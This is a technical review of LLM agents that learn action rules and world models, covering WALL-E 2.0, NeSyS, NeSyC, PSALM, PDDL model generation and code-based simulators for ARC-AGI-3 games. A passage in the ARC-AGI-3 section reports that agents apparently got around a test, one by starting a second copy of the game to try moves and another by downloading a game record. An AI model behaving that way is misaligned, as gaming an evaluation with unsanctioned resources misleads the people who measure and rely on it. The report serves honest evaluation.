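WALL-E 2.0 had the highest average score, 15.3%, compared with 10.3% for DreamerV3, 8.3% for WALL-E 1.0 and 7.4% for IfR. Much of this lead comes from the survival world, where it scored 50.8%. Without that world, its average score would be 9.3%, about the same as DreamerV3's 9.5%, and its lead over IfR in reward would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.4. Its rewards also varied most between runs in the survival world. Cows shoot arrows there, so a run may end early if the agent starts near a herd.

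### What the learned knowledge contributes

To test whether the rules improved the world model, Zhou and colleagues collected actions whose results the LLM had predicted wrongly without rules. Over the five learning episodes, the share of these mistakes that the rules corrected rose from 0% to 92.3%, while the agent's average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7. With a library of successful plans instead of rules, the reward reached only 4.5. The 92.3% covers only cases that the LLM got wrong without rules, so it excludes any new mistakes that the rules introduced elsewhere.

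They also removed or moved parts of the system:

| Version | Average reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 3.6 | 4.0% |
| Agent and LLM world model, no learned knowledge | 3.8 | 4.1% |
| Learned knowledge in the agent's prompt, no world model | 5.5 | 7.4% |
| Learned knowledge in the world model (WALL-E 2.0) | 6.7 | 15.3% |
| Learned knowledge in both | 6.3 | 13.1% |
| Action rules without graphs | 5.1 | 8.3% |
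| Graphs without action rules | 4.4 | 5.2% |
| WALL-E 2.0 limited to one rule | 4.3 | 8.1% |
| WALL-E 2.0 without pruning | 1.5 | 1.6% |

Having the LLM check its own proposed actions added almost nothing, presumably because it used the same false beliefs to propose an action and to predict its result. The learned knowledge helped more when code applied it than when the agent read it in a prompt. But when the rules weren't pruned, the agent did much worse than with no learned knowledge, because faulty or conflicting rules could block good actions.

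The second test was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cooling a lettuce and putting it on a countertop. WALL-E 2.0 completed 98% of 134 test tasks after four rounds of learning. WALL-E 1.0 and RAFA, an LLM planner that learns no rules, each completed 95%, or about four fewer tasks. ALFWorld's physical rules mostly match common sense, which makes it a weaker test of learning than Mars.

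### Why several changes at once are harder

WALL-E 2.0's advantage largely disappeared when more than one kind of rule changed. IfR earned more reward than WALL-E 2.0 in all three worlds with two changes. The gap was only 0.1 in the world with altered survival and tasks, where WALL-E 1.0 did slightly better than both. Even ReAct, which keeps no rules between episodes, earned 6.7 in the world with altered terrain and survival, while WALL-E 2.0 earned 5.5. With only nine runs per world, some of these differences could be due to chance.

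Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules describe particular mechanisms and miss more complex ones. Each rule checks a single action. If making a table requires diamonds, diamonds come from stone, and the ground near the stone is deadly, the agent has to combine these facts into a plan. A rule can reject a bad action in that plan but can't supply the other steps.

The rules are also harder to discover. Tang and colleagues found that IfR had learned only about 28% of the true rules. Terrain rules were the easiest to learn and task dependencies the hardest, probably because task dependencies involve more possibilities.

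But missing rules explain only part of the difficulty. When Tang and colleagues gave ReAct the true rules of the world with altered survival and tasks, its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, still well below the 7.9 it earned in the default world with that world's rules.

*RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that using rules is a separate problem from learning them. Its system learns rules about roles, such as "source of a resource", and then works out which objects play each role in a new world. Across the seven altered worlds, the average reward was 6.5 when a small LLM, Qwen3-8B, chose the actions, and 12.2 when a handwritten planner chose them using the same representation and learning method. With all three kinds of change combined, the planner raised the reward from 3.0 to 6.5. A stronger LLM might close part of this gap.

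### Overriding the model or adjusting its probabilities

In WALL-E 2.0, the code's verdict replaces the LLM's prediction whenever the two disagree. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, combine them more gradually. Their team includes two of WALL-E's developers. The system, NeSyS, has several candidates for the next state, each with a probability *p* from the LLM. Each rule gives a candidate a verdict, usually between −1 (wrong) and 1 (right), or 0 if it doesn't apply. The program then calculates:

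```
E         = sum of (rule's weight × rule's verdict)
γ         = 1 + ln( highest p / lowest p )
new score = p × exp( γ × E )
```

Suppose the LLM gives "the pickaxe appears" a probability of 0.8 and "nothing changes" 0.2. Then γ is 1 + ln 4 ≈ 2.39. If one rule with a weight of 1 gives the first candidate a verdict of −1, that candidate's score falls to 0.8 × exp(−2.39) ≈ 0.07, and "nothing changes" becomes the prediction because its score is still 0.2. If the rule's weight is only 0.5, the first candidate's score falls to 0.24 and it remains the prediction.

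The formula makes γ large enough that a single rule counting against the LLM's most likely candidate at full strength can push it below the least likely one. A confident rule can therefore almost override the LLM, while weak or conflicting rules leave the LLM to determine the choice.

NeSyS also trains the LLM and the rules to complement each other. GPT-5-mini writes a rule for each group of similar mistakes, and NeSyS keeps the rule if it improves accuracy on a separate set of questions. NeSyS then trains the LLM on 35–60% of the data, mainly examples that few rules cover, and looks for new rules to correct the remaining mistakes.

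Zhao and colleagues tested this on elementary science tasks, online shopping and crafting. The models usually had to pick the correct next state from several candidates. The table gives average accuracy across the three environments.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM trained on all the data, no rules | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| LLM reads the rules' verdicts as text | 49.0% | 56.5% |
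| NeSyS | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| NeSyS with γ fixed at 1 | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Rules eliminate candidates outright | 82.3% | 83.6% |

Eliminating candidates worked almost as well as adjusting their probabilities. It mattered much more that the program applied the rules directly, without relying on a small LLM to understand them, and that the rules had enough influence. Ordinary training on all the data still did better than NeSyS in one of the six combinations of model and environment, with Qwen3-4B reaching 90.1% on crafting compared with 88.4% for NeSyS.

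The version that reads verdicts as text imitates WALL-E 2.0, but Zhao and colleagues don't present it as an exact reproduction. WALL-E 2.0 also lets code override predictions, and on Mars it used GPT-4, a much larger model. The imitation's low scores are therefore poor evidence against WALL-E 2.0.

A bigger difference between the systems is how they treat imperfect rules. WALL-E 2.0 deletes a rule after one wrong verdict, while NeSyS keeps it if it helps on balance. In the crafting environment, individual NeSyS rules favoured the right candidate in 22–26% of the cases where they applied, favoured a wrong one in about 14%, and tied in the rest. The combined predictions were still accurate because other rules and the LLM outweighed many of the errors. Such rules are useful for prediction, but a guard built from them would sometimes block legitimate actions.

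Better predictions also improved an agent's performance in a small test of 100 online shopping sessions, where one-step lookahead with the rules raised its average reward from 0.276 to 0.328. Lookahead without the rules gave no improvement, similar to the result on Mars for the world model without learned knowledge.

### How far the results still apply

The WALL-E 2.0 experiments used GPT-4 for the Mars tests and GPT-3.5-Instruct for the ALFWorld tests, both of which are now old. The IfR results came from the original Mars study, so WALL-E 2.0 and IfR may have used different versions of GPT-4.

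In October 2026, Xiao and colleagues published new tests of WALL-E and IfR on the seven altered worlds. Both methods again had five episodes to learn each world. RoleWorld learned only in the default world, with help from a stronger model, and adapted during the test.

| Average reward | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| WALL-E | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| IfR | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| RoleWorld | 6.5 | 8.1 |

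IfR now scored higher overall than WALL-E with both models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, WALL-E did better only in the survival world and the world with altered survival and tasks. A newer LLM may be better at following rules in its prompt, which would reduce the advantage of putting them into code, but these experiments didn't test this. Absolute scores are also hard to compare because the setups differ. For example, ReAct averaged 4.6 with GPT-4 in the original study, more than it did here with the newer model.

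The old scores are therefore weak evidence that WALL-E 2.0 is better than IfR. The evidence that learned rules can help at all is stronger, since WALL-E scored 2.4 points higher than ReAct with GPT-5.6 Luna. With Qwen3-8B it scored no higher than ReAct, perhaps because the same small model had to discover the rules, write the code and choose the actions.

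## How agents learn logical action rules by forming and testing hypotheses

WALL-E 2.0's rules only have to correct an LLM's mistaken predictions, so they can leave much of an environment undescribed. A planner, however, needs rules that give the preconditions and effects of every action it might use. *NESYC* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns such rules for household and robot tasks. An LLM proposes general rules from a few recorded experiences, and a logic solver tests each rule against the recorded successes and failures. If an action fails during a task, the agent adds the failure to its records and revises the rules.

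### The language of the rules

NeSyC uses answer set programming (ASP), a language for logic programs. A rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right:

```
openable(D) :- closed(D), not locked(D).
```

As in FORGE's Datalog rules, `:-` means "if". The variable D can stand for any door, so the agent can open any door that is closed and not locked. A rule without conditions is a fact, such as `closed(office_door)`. A rule without a conclusion is a constraint, which lists conditions that must never hold together. A solver looks for answer sets, which are collections of facts that satisfy the whole program. If the program describes a planning problem, each answer set contains a plan.

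As in Datalog, the solver treats anything it can't derive as false (negation as failure), so an agent that knows nothing about the lock will assume the door is unlocked. LEANGUARD would deny an action if this evidence were missing, but a learning agent can try the handle to find out whether the door is locked.

### A rule for opening doors

NeSyC starts with a handful of recorded episodes. An LLM translates each step into the facts before the action, the action, and the facts afterwards. Steps in which the action worked are positive examples, and steps in which it failed are negative ones. NeSyC then looks for rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, which is a standard problem in inductive logic programming.

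Suppose the records contain three attempts to open a door:

| Attempt | Door | Closed | Wooden | Locked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kitchen | yes | yes | no | opens |
| 2 | Office | yes | no | yes | fails |
| 3 | Office | yes | no | no | opens |

The LLM reads the examples in random batches. If it has seen only attempt 1, it might propose that any closed door will open. This rule is too general, because it also covers attempt 2. After seeing attempt 2, the LLM might require the door to be wooden and unlocked, because the two doors differ in both ways. That rule fits the first two attempts but is too narrow, because it excludes attempt 3. Attempts 2 and 3 involve the same door and differ only in the lock, so they show that the material doesn't matter.

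The solver tests each rule on all the examples, including those outside the LLM's latest batch, and calculates a score:

```
score = share of positive examples covered
        − share of negative examples covered
```

| Conditions in the rule | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `closed(D)` | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| `closed(D), wooden(D), not locked(D)` | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0.5 |
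| `closed(D), not locked(D)` | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 |

The LLM receives the result as feedback and revises its rules over several rounds. It also follows instructions in its prompt to test for subsumption, which means checking whether one rule is more general than another. Here the last rule is more general than the second, since it covers every door the second covers.

After the final round, NeSyC keeps the highest-scoring rules, even if they still get some examples wrong. A few mislabelled examples therefore lower a good rule's score but don't necessarily eliminate it. WALL-E 2.0, by contrast, deletes a rule after it gets a single example wrong.

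### Revision after a failed action

To carry out a task, the LLM translates the request and the current observation into facts, and the solver uses the learned rules to compute a plan. The agent takes one action, and the LLM judges from the next observation whether it worked. If it did, the solver plans again from the new situation. If it failed, NeSyC adds the latest experiences to its records and returns to forming and testing rules. The score gives more weight to examples from the current environment, so a few new failures can outweigh older ones from other environments.

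In the published algorithm, the agent revises its rules only after an action fails. This works well for rules that are too general, because they lead the agent to try things that don't work. But a rule that is too narrow keeps the agent from getting the experience that would correct it. An agent that believes only wooden doors open, for instance, will never try a metal one. In the example, the agent could correct its rule because attempt 3 was already in the records.

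### How well NeSyC performed

Choi and colleagues tested NeSyC in two household simulators (ALFWorld and VirtualHome), a simplified version of Minecraft, and RLBench, which simulates a robot arm. NeSyC started with 5 to 15 recorded episodes per environment. In the stable setting, the environment behaved as it had in the recordings. In the most changeable setting, object states, goals and the preconditions of actions could change during an episode.

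The table shows success rates for NeSyC and two of the baselines, all using GPT-4o. AutoGen is a framework in which several LLM agents work together without a logic solver. CLMASP combines an LLM with an ASP solver, but its rules come from experts and never change.

| Environment | AutoGen, stable | CLMASP, stable | NeSyC, stable | AutoGen, changing | CLMASP, changing | NeSyC, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
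| ALFWorld | 58.5% | 88.5% | 82.9% | 30.9% | 23.8% | 70.7% |
| VirtualHome | 44.3% | 76.4% | 82.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Minecraft | 51.1% | 94.4% | 92.2% | 25.6% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| RLBench | 43.3% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 21.7% | 0.0% | 79.0% |

The expert rules were better in three of the four stable environments but failed badly once conditions changed, while NeSyC lost only 4 to 12 points. Averaged across settings, including an intermediate one, NeSyC's advantage over AutoGen ranged from about 31 points in ALFWorld to 54 in Minecraft. The paper's introduction gives 33.6 points for ALFWorld, which doesn't match its detailed results.

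NeSyC was also robust to errors in its data. In a separate ALFWorld test, its success rate was 90.9% whether or not some recordings were labeled with the wrong outcome. CLMASP's success rate fell from 97.0% to 69.7% when its expert rules contained comparable errors.

Choi and colleagues then removed parts of the system in ALFWorld:

| Version | Success, stable | Success, changing |
|---|---|---|
| Full NeSyC | 82.9% | 70.7% |
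| No subsumption prompt | 41.5% | 36.6% |
| LLM plans step by step instead of the solver | 69.1% | 24.4% |
| LLM plans from a simple prompt instead of the solver | 48.8% | 17.1% |
| No subsumption prompt, and LLM plans from a simple prompt | 25.2% | 3.3% |

These tests remove the solver from planning but still use it to check hypotheses. The closest evidence on checking comes from comparing GPT-4o's first rules with its rules after several rounds of feedback. Feedback raised task success from 64.2% to 90.2%, although the rules' average score rose only from 0.75 to 0.79. Such a small improvement in the rules can probably matter this much because one wrong precondition is enough to ruin a plan. Feedback did not help the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, whose success rate fell from 43.9% to 40.2% as its rules kept conflicting.

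A real robot arm tidying a desk succeeded more often when the causes of its failures were described. The recordings had not covered how to grip the blocks of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Under changing conditions, the robot succeeded 11% of the time when the LLM recorded only whether each action had worked, and 44% when it also described the cause of a failure. Descriptions written by a person raised this to 56%. Success fell to 33% when the LLM also suggested corrected experiences, but rose to 67% when a person supplied the corrections. These percentages are all multiples of one-ninth, so the test was probably very small.

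Running a solver during a task can be too slow for a robot, so in *NeSyPr* (Choi, Kim and Woo, 2025) a small language model learns from a symbolic planner's solutions in advance and then plans without the planner. But the model stores this knowledge as vectors, which a person can't read and correct the way they can an ASP rule.

### What a failed or successful action reveals

The same kind of learning can produce PDDL action models. If an action succeeds, any fact that was false beforehand cannot be a precondition, and the differences between the states before and after show the action's effects. If it fails, at least one of the facts that were false beforehand must be a precondition.

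Suppose a robot doesn't know when it can pick up block A. It considers four possible preconditions: A is on the table, nothing is on top of A, the robot's hand is empty, and nothing is on top of block B.

| Trial | A on table | A clear | Hand empty | B clear | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true | fails | The hand must be empty |
| 2 | true | false | true | true | fails | A must be clear |
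| 3 | true | true | true | false | succeeds | B need not be clear |

After trial 3, the robot is holding A, its hand is no longer empty, and A is no longer on the table. These changes are effects of the action. The robot still can't tell whether A has to be on the table for the action to work, because A started there in every trial.

Each failure was easy to interpret because only one candidate condition was false. If the robot's hand had been full and A had been covered, the failure would not have shown which of the two mattered. As with the airline's cancellation tool, trials can reveal only the conditions that the environment enforces.

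### PSALM and its dependence on error messages

*Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (Zhu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduces PSALM, a system that learns this way. It receives the predicates, the names and parameters of the actions, and one problem to solve. An LLM proposes a sequence of actions, often by extending a partial plan from the planner. PSALM runs the sequence until an action fails, then updates its model of the actions' preconditions and effects. A conventional program infers some of these from the error message and the changes in the state, and the LLM guesses others.

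PSALM gives each new guess a probability of 1 and multiplies that probability by 0.8 in every round in which the LLM doesn't repeat the guess. Conditions from the conventional program keep their probability of 1. PSALM then samples a complete action model from these probabilities and gives it to the planner. Learning ends when a plan reaches the goal.

In seven domains from planning competitions, PSALM recovered every precondition and effect after practising on one problem per domain. The planner then solved all 20 test problems in each domain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the LLMs that planned directly, solved 36.4% on average. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote action models without feedback, got 41% to 70% of the preconditions and effects right, but planning with its models solved no problems in six domains and 5% in the seventh.

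The LLM mainly made learning faster. PSALM still recovered the complete models when random actions replaced the LLM's plans, or when only the conventional program inferred the rules, but it needed more steps. Error messages mattered more. In these simulations, a message identifies an unsatisfied precondition, so PSALM doesn't have to guess which of several possible causes made an action fail. Without the messages, PSALM needed seven times as many steps in a simple domain and never found the full model in a harder one.

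Failures in real environments rarely come with such clear error messages. The successor, *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), works from images and uses an LLM to predict the missing messages. In ALFRED, a simulated home that the agent sees only in part, PSALM-V completed 74% of tasks, compared with 37% for Claude 3.7 planning directly. Its action models were compared with the correct ones using an F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra conditions. They scored 91 out of 100, but only 64 without the predicted error messages. With a real robot arm, PSALM-V learned the full rules of block stacking in about nine steps, although the arm sometimes moved the wrong block.

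### Testing a model in both directions

A planner gives little help in repairing a bad action model. If the model is missing one effect, the planner may find no plan at all, leaving the agent with nothing to try. *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning* (Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a measure called the exploration walk. A program generates random sequences of actions that are possible in the LLM's model and checks whether they also run in the environment. It then checks whether the model allows sequences that run in the environment.

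The two directions catch different mistakes. If a model omits the condition about locks, it will generate a walk in which the agent opens a locked door, and that action will fail in the environment. If a model allows only wooden doors to open, a walk from the environment that includes opening a metal door will fail in the model. Checking the environment's walks against the model therefore exposes overly narrow rules that NeSyC's agent might never test. But this check requires an environment where random actions are harmless, so it cannot be used on an airline's live booking system.

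The walks also give partial credit, so the program can rank faulty models by how close they are to correct. The LLM proposes revisions, and the program continues from the most promising ones. With GPT-4 in ten domains, this method solved 66% of problems on average, compared with 34% for models written in a single attempt and 29% when GPT-4 planned directly.

However, the descriptions given to the LLM in this experiment already listed each action's preconditions and effects in English, according to *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026). Interaction with the environment mostly helped the LLM correct its translation of these descriptions into logical rules.

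### Action models written from text alone

Liu and colleagues' own system, LLM-DMGR, never acts in an environment. It receives each action's name, its parameters, and a shorter description of how it changes the situation. A program extracts relations from the text, such as "robot, at, room", and adds definitions from dictionaries of nouns and verbs. The LLM then writes one action at a time. A syntax checker and a second LLM prompt check for errors, such as using both `tile-clear` and `tile-free` for the same property.

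When the model is complete, two planners try to solve a sample problem. If either succeeds, the process ends. Otherwise, LLM agents discuss the planners' error reports and propose changes.

| Method | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 53% | 71% |
| One attempt with step-by-step reasoning | 86% | 84% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues' method, rerun | 88% | 79% |
| LLM-DMGR | 95% | 93% |

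These figures are the average share of problems solved across ten domains. Much of LLM-DMGR's lead comes from the hardest domain, a robot bartender, where it solved 47% and 33% of problems and no other method solved any.

Liu and colleagues count a problem as solved if a planner finds a plan *under the generated model*, without running the plan in a separate environment, so their higher figures don't necessarily show an improvement over the 66% in the 2024 experiment. If a model leaves out the condition about locks, the planner will find a plan that goes through a locked door, and this counts as a success. The same omission would make it easier to pass the check that ends the process.

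A second measure suggests that such omissions were uncommon. On average, LLM-DMGR's models contained 98–99% of the correct preconditions and 97% of the correct effects, according to comparisons that two of the researchers checked by hand. However, this measure does not count any wrong conditions that the LLM added.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) uses a stricter test. Its system also writes action models from text, and it can edit files, run a planner and have another LLM check the plan against the description. It can't access the test environment until it has finished. A program then executes the plan there and counts it as correct only if every action is possible and the goal is reached. PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of 106 problems from four domains. Adapted versions of earlier systems for writing PDDL solved at most 45.3%, well below the best result for LLMs that planned directly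 (74.5%), which suggests that using a faulty action model can be worse than using none.

### Where the predicates come from

All of these methods can learn only rules that the available predicates can express. Suppose the door example had no predicate `locked`. Attempts 2 and 3 would then both be described as a closed metal door, despite their different results, so no rule could cover one and exclude the other. The highest-scoring rule would be that closed wooden doors open, with a score of 0.5, and NeSyC would keep it even though the material is irrelevant. More attempts would not fix this. The example is realistic, since the 39 predicates that Choi and colleagues list for their evaluation include `closed` and `plugged_in` but not `locked`.

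People supply the predicates for both PSALM and PSALM-V, so these systems learn how known properties relate to actions but do not discover new ones. Zhu and colleagues argue in the PSALM paper that listing the predicates takes an expert much less work than writing every precondition and effect. That is true of block stacking, which needs only a few predicates, but in an unfamiliar environment, finding out which properties matter may be most of the work.

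LLM-DMGR, PDDLCoder and the method of Mahdavi and colleagues have an LLM invent the predicates. Researchers can't check these predicates by comparing their names with those in a reference model, because `tile-clear` and `tile-free` may be equally good. They can instead execute the plans, as Laule and colleagues do, because an invented predicate is adequate if the plans that rely on it work.

In one of PDDLCoder's test domains, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs, and several rings can be stacked on one peg. The description doesn't mention that the robot can't remove a ring from under another one. The LLM has to work out from its general knowledge of rings and pegs that the planning model must represent which ring is on top to produce valid plans. Laule and colleagues report that LLMs often miss this, but that the LLM reviewing the plan can catch the mistake.

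This method invents predicates from text and common sense, so it would be less useful if the relevant property were unfamiliar. InterPreT, a robot system from 2024, instead infers both predicates and action rules from comments that a person makes while the robot works, according to Zhu and colleagues. The fully learnable reward machines described earlier learn their predicates from rewards without such help, but nobody can tell what those predicates mean.

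The value of an invented predicate also has to keep matching the environment. This is easy in PDDLCoder's tests because the description gives the full starting situation and only the robot's actions change it, so the planner can work out which ring is on top at every step without new observations. In an office, someone else might lock the door after the robot has made its plan. The robot would then need a way to detect whether the door is locked, which inventing the predicate `locked` does not provide.

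## Programs as world models in the unknown games of ARC-AGI-3

The agents that learned rules in the last two sections usually knew their goal, and most also knew the names of their actions. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games, provides neither. An agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to find out by playing what the buttons do, which rules the game follows and how to win. Several groups have had agents write what they learn as a program that simulates the game, so the agents can try out moves before making them. Such agents have completed nearly all the public games, but some recent models do about as well without being required to write a program.

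### The games and their scoring

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and François Chollet co-founded. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the agent presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or, in some games, undoes its last move. Nothing changes until the agent acts. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

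The foundation published 25 games and held back 110, of which 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for a competition. The held-out games are harder and mostly use different rules, so a high score on the public games may not carry over to them. In an early test, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game when it used a harness (the program around a model) that researchers had built with three other games in mind. On another public game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

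The score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many actions the agent needs for each level it completes:

```
level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²,  at most 1.15
```

The human figure comes from the median player among those who completed the level. An agent that takes 100 actions where this player took 10 scores 1%. (The equation in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.) A game's score is the average over all its levels, weighted by level number, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

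Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. An agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 10 actions and then gets stuck. Its scores on those levels are 1, 0.25 and 1, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 30%.

Thinking, writing code and running simulations do not count as actions, so an agent can spend hours on a simulation to save a few actions. When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private set.

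### From WorldCoder to executable world models

LLM agents that write their world model as code began with WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024. The agent acts, and the LLM writes a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward. This program makes all the predictions, whereas the code rules in WALL-E 2.0 only correct an LLM's predictions. If the program gets a recorded step wrong, the LLM uses that step to repair it.

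Among the programs that fit the record, WorldCoder also looks for an optimistic one, in which the agent can reach a reward, as Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues explain in *Twin* (2026). The agent can then try to reach that reward, and if it doesn't arrive, the agent learns that the program is wrong.

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, adapted this approach to the new games. The agent is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a simple script with no knowledge of the games prompts it to follow a loop:

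1. **Write.** The agent writes a Python program that works out the game's state, calculates the result of an action and draws the next frame.
2. **Replay.** A verifier runs the recorded actions through the program and compares each predicted frame with the real one, cell by cell.
3. **Repair.** The agent corrects the program wherever the frames differ.
4. **Simplify.** The agent replaces special cases with general rules. For example, "the player stops at column 17" might become "grey cells stop the player", which is more likely to hold on the next level.
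5. **Plan.** The agent searches for a sequence of actions that completes the level in the program.
6. **Act.** Another program carries out the plan one action at a time. If a real frame differs from the prediction, it stops and the agent returns to step 3.

With GPT-5.4, the agent completed 8 of the 25 public games and scored 41.29%. With GPT-5.5, it completed 15 and scored 58.12%. Results varied a lot between runs, and on one game the agent scored 100% with GPT-5.4 but 57.8% with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong program too early and keeps refining it without considering alternatives.

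Earlier versions of the test let agents get around the problem. One agent apparently started a second copy of the game and tried out moves there, which gave it a perfect simulator without building one. Another seems to have downloaded a record of the game from the internet. Rodionov closed these loopholes and discarded the affected results.

### Two programs that fit the same observations

A program can reproduce every recorded frame and still be wrong. Suppose a game has a single row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a player (P) and a blue block (B). The agent has pressed "right" twice:

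```
start         P . . B .
after right   . P . B .
after right   . . P B .
```

The agent might write either of these programs, where `move` is 1 for right and −1 for left:

```
def step_wall(p, b, move):
    if p + move == b:
        return p, b             # the block stops the player
    return p + move, b

def step_box(p, b, move):
    if p + move == b:
        return b, b + move      # the player pushes the block
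    return p + move, b
```

Both programs pass the replay check, because the player has not yet touched the block. Simplification doesn't help either, since neither program is clearly simpler. They differ only in what they predict for the next press of "right":

| Next action | Wall program | Box program | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | `. P . B .` | `. P . B .` | no |
| Right | `. . P B .` | `. . . P B` | yes |

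If the block disappears when the player reaches it, both programs are wrong, and the agent has a new observation to explain.

The test uses an extra action, which would lower a perfect level score to (10/11)² = 83% if the human baseline for the level is 10 actions. It is worthwhile if the way to the goal leads past the block, but not if the goal is on the left, where both programs give the same plan. In some games, a test might also make the level impossible to complete without restarting, for example by pushing a box into a corner.

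### What each part of the loop contributes

Rodionov's first agent combined a program, simplification and verification, so its scores don't show which of them helped. In July 2026, Rodionov, in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models…?*, compared four versions of a simpler agent, each adding one requirement to the one before:

- **Text:** the agent keeps a written description of the game.
- **Program:** it also maintains a simulator and a planner, in whatever form it likes.
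- **Simplification:** the script also prompts it repeatedly to simplify them.
- **Verification:** it also has to reproduce every recorded frame, and it receives templates and verifier programs for doing so.

Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average score, with token use in brackets. Token use is in millions, weighted so that input counts for much less than output.

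| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

Removing verification lowered the score in all four rows, by 0.6 to 8.6 points. Removing simplification as well lowered it by another 3.4 to 8.4 points in three rows, but raised it by 2.9 points in the weakest setting. Repeated rewriting may do more harm than good when an agent does not yet understand the game. Removing the program too, leaving only the text, raised the score in three of the four rows. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the agent scored 7.7 points higher when it did not have to maintain a program.

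The full set of requirements beat plain text every time, by 2.3 to 13.1 points, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many weighted tokens. A better model with more reasoning made a bigger difference, raising the average score over the four versions from 34.4 in the top row to 72.5 in the bottom one.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. On one game, the verification version scored 4.8 in the bottom row but between 48 and 100 in the other three rows. A single failure like this can lower the average over 25 games by almost 4 points. The verification version also differs from the others in its templates and tools, so the replay check may not account for all of the improvement.

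All four versions could run Python, and the agent with the text description could write short scripts when they seemed useful. The experiment therefore tests whether developers should make an agent maintain a simulator, not whether the agent could manage without code.

Rodionov then tested slightly updated text and verification versions with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Effort | Text: score | Levels completed | Cost | Verification: score | Levels completed | Cost |
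|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | 92.3 | 178 of 183 | 32 | 99.0 | 183 of 183 | 91 |
| Maximum | 96.0 | 183 of 183 | 31 | 98.8 | 183 of 183 | 103 |

At maximum effort, the text version completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the sum of the human figures. Verification still raised the score a little, at about three times the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so Rodionov warns that its training data may have included them. Skoutnev and colleagues report that this data ends in February 2026, a month before the games were released, which makes this less likely.

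### How Twin and OPINE-World choose what to try

In Rodionov's experiments, the agent could skip the replay check. Skoutnev and colleagues, including WorldCoder's Kevin Ellis, built Twin, a harness that enforces it. Twin blocks every move until the agent's program reproduces all recorded transitions.

Finding the goal is harder than learning the rules, because every action provides evidence about the rules but only a completed level shows what counts as winning. If the program fits the record but contains no known way to win, Twin searches it for reachable states that look like progress, such as one where a colour has disappeared. The agent then turns the most promising candidate into a test for having won, such as "every tile matches the pattern on the card". This test must be false for every frame so far, since none of them ended the level.

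Twin plans the shortest route to the candidate state and follows it. There are three possible results:

- The level ends, which confirms the goal.
- The agent reaches the state but the level continues, so Twin never proposes that state again.
- A prediction fails along the way. The agent repairs the program, and the goal remains untested.

When Twin has no candidate to test, it probes by pressing an untried key or clicking somewhere new. Probes made up 7.1% of its actions, and the rest followed plans it had already tried out in the program.

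Twin's first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed. But it keeps only one program at a time, so it does not look for an action that would distinguish between two programs, as in the block example. It detects that a block is a box only when a plan or a probe happens to push it.

The programs generalized beyond the recorded moves. When the agent took an action for the first time in a given state, the program predicted the whole next frame correctly 79% of the time. Skoutnev and colleagues also tested the finished programs on actions that the agent had never taken in the states it visited, and 70% of the predictions were exact.

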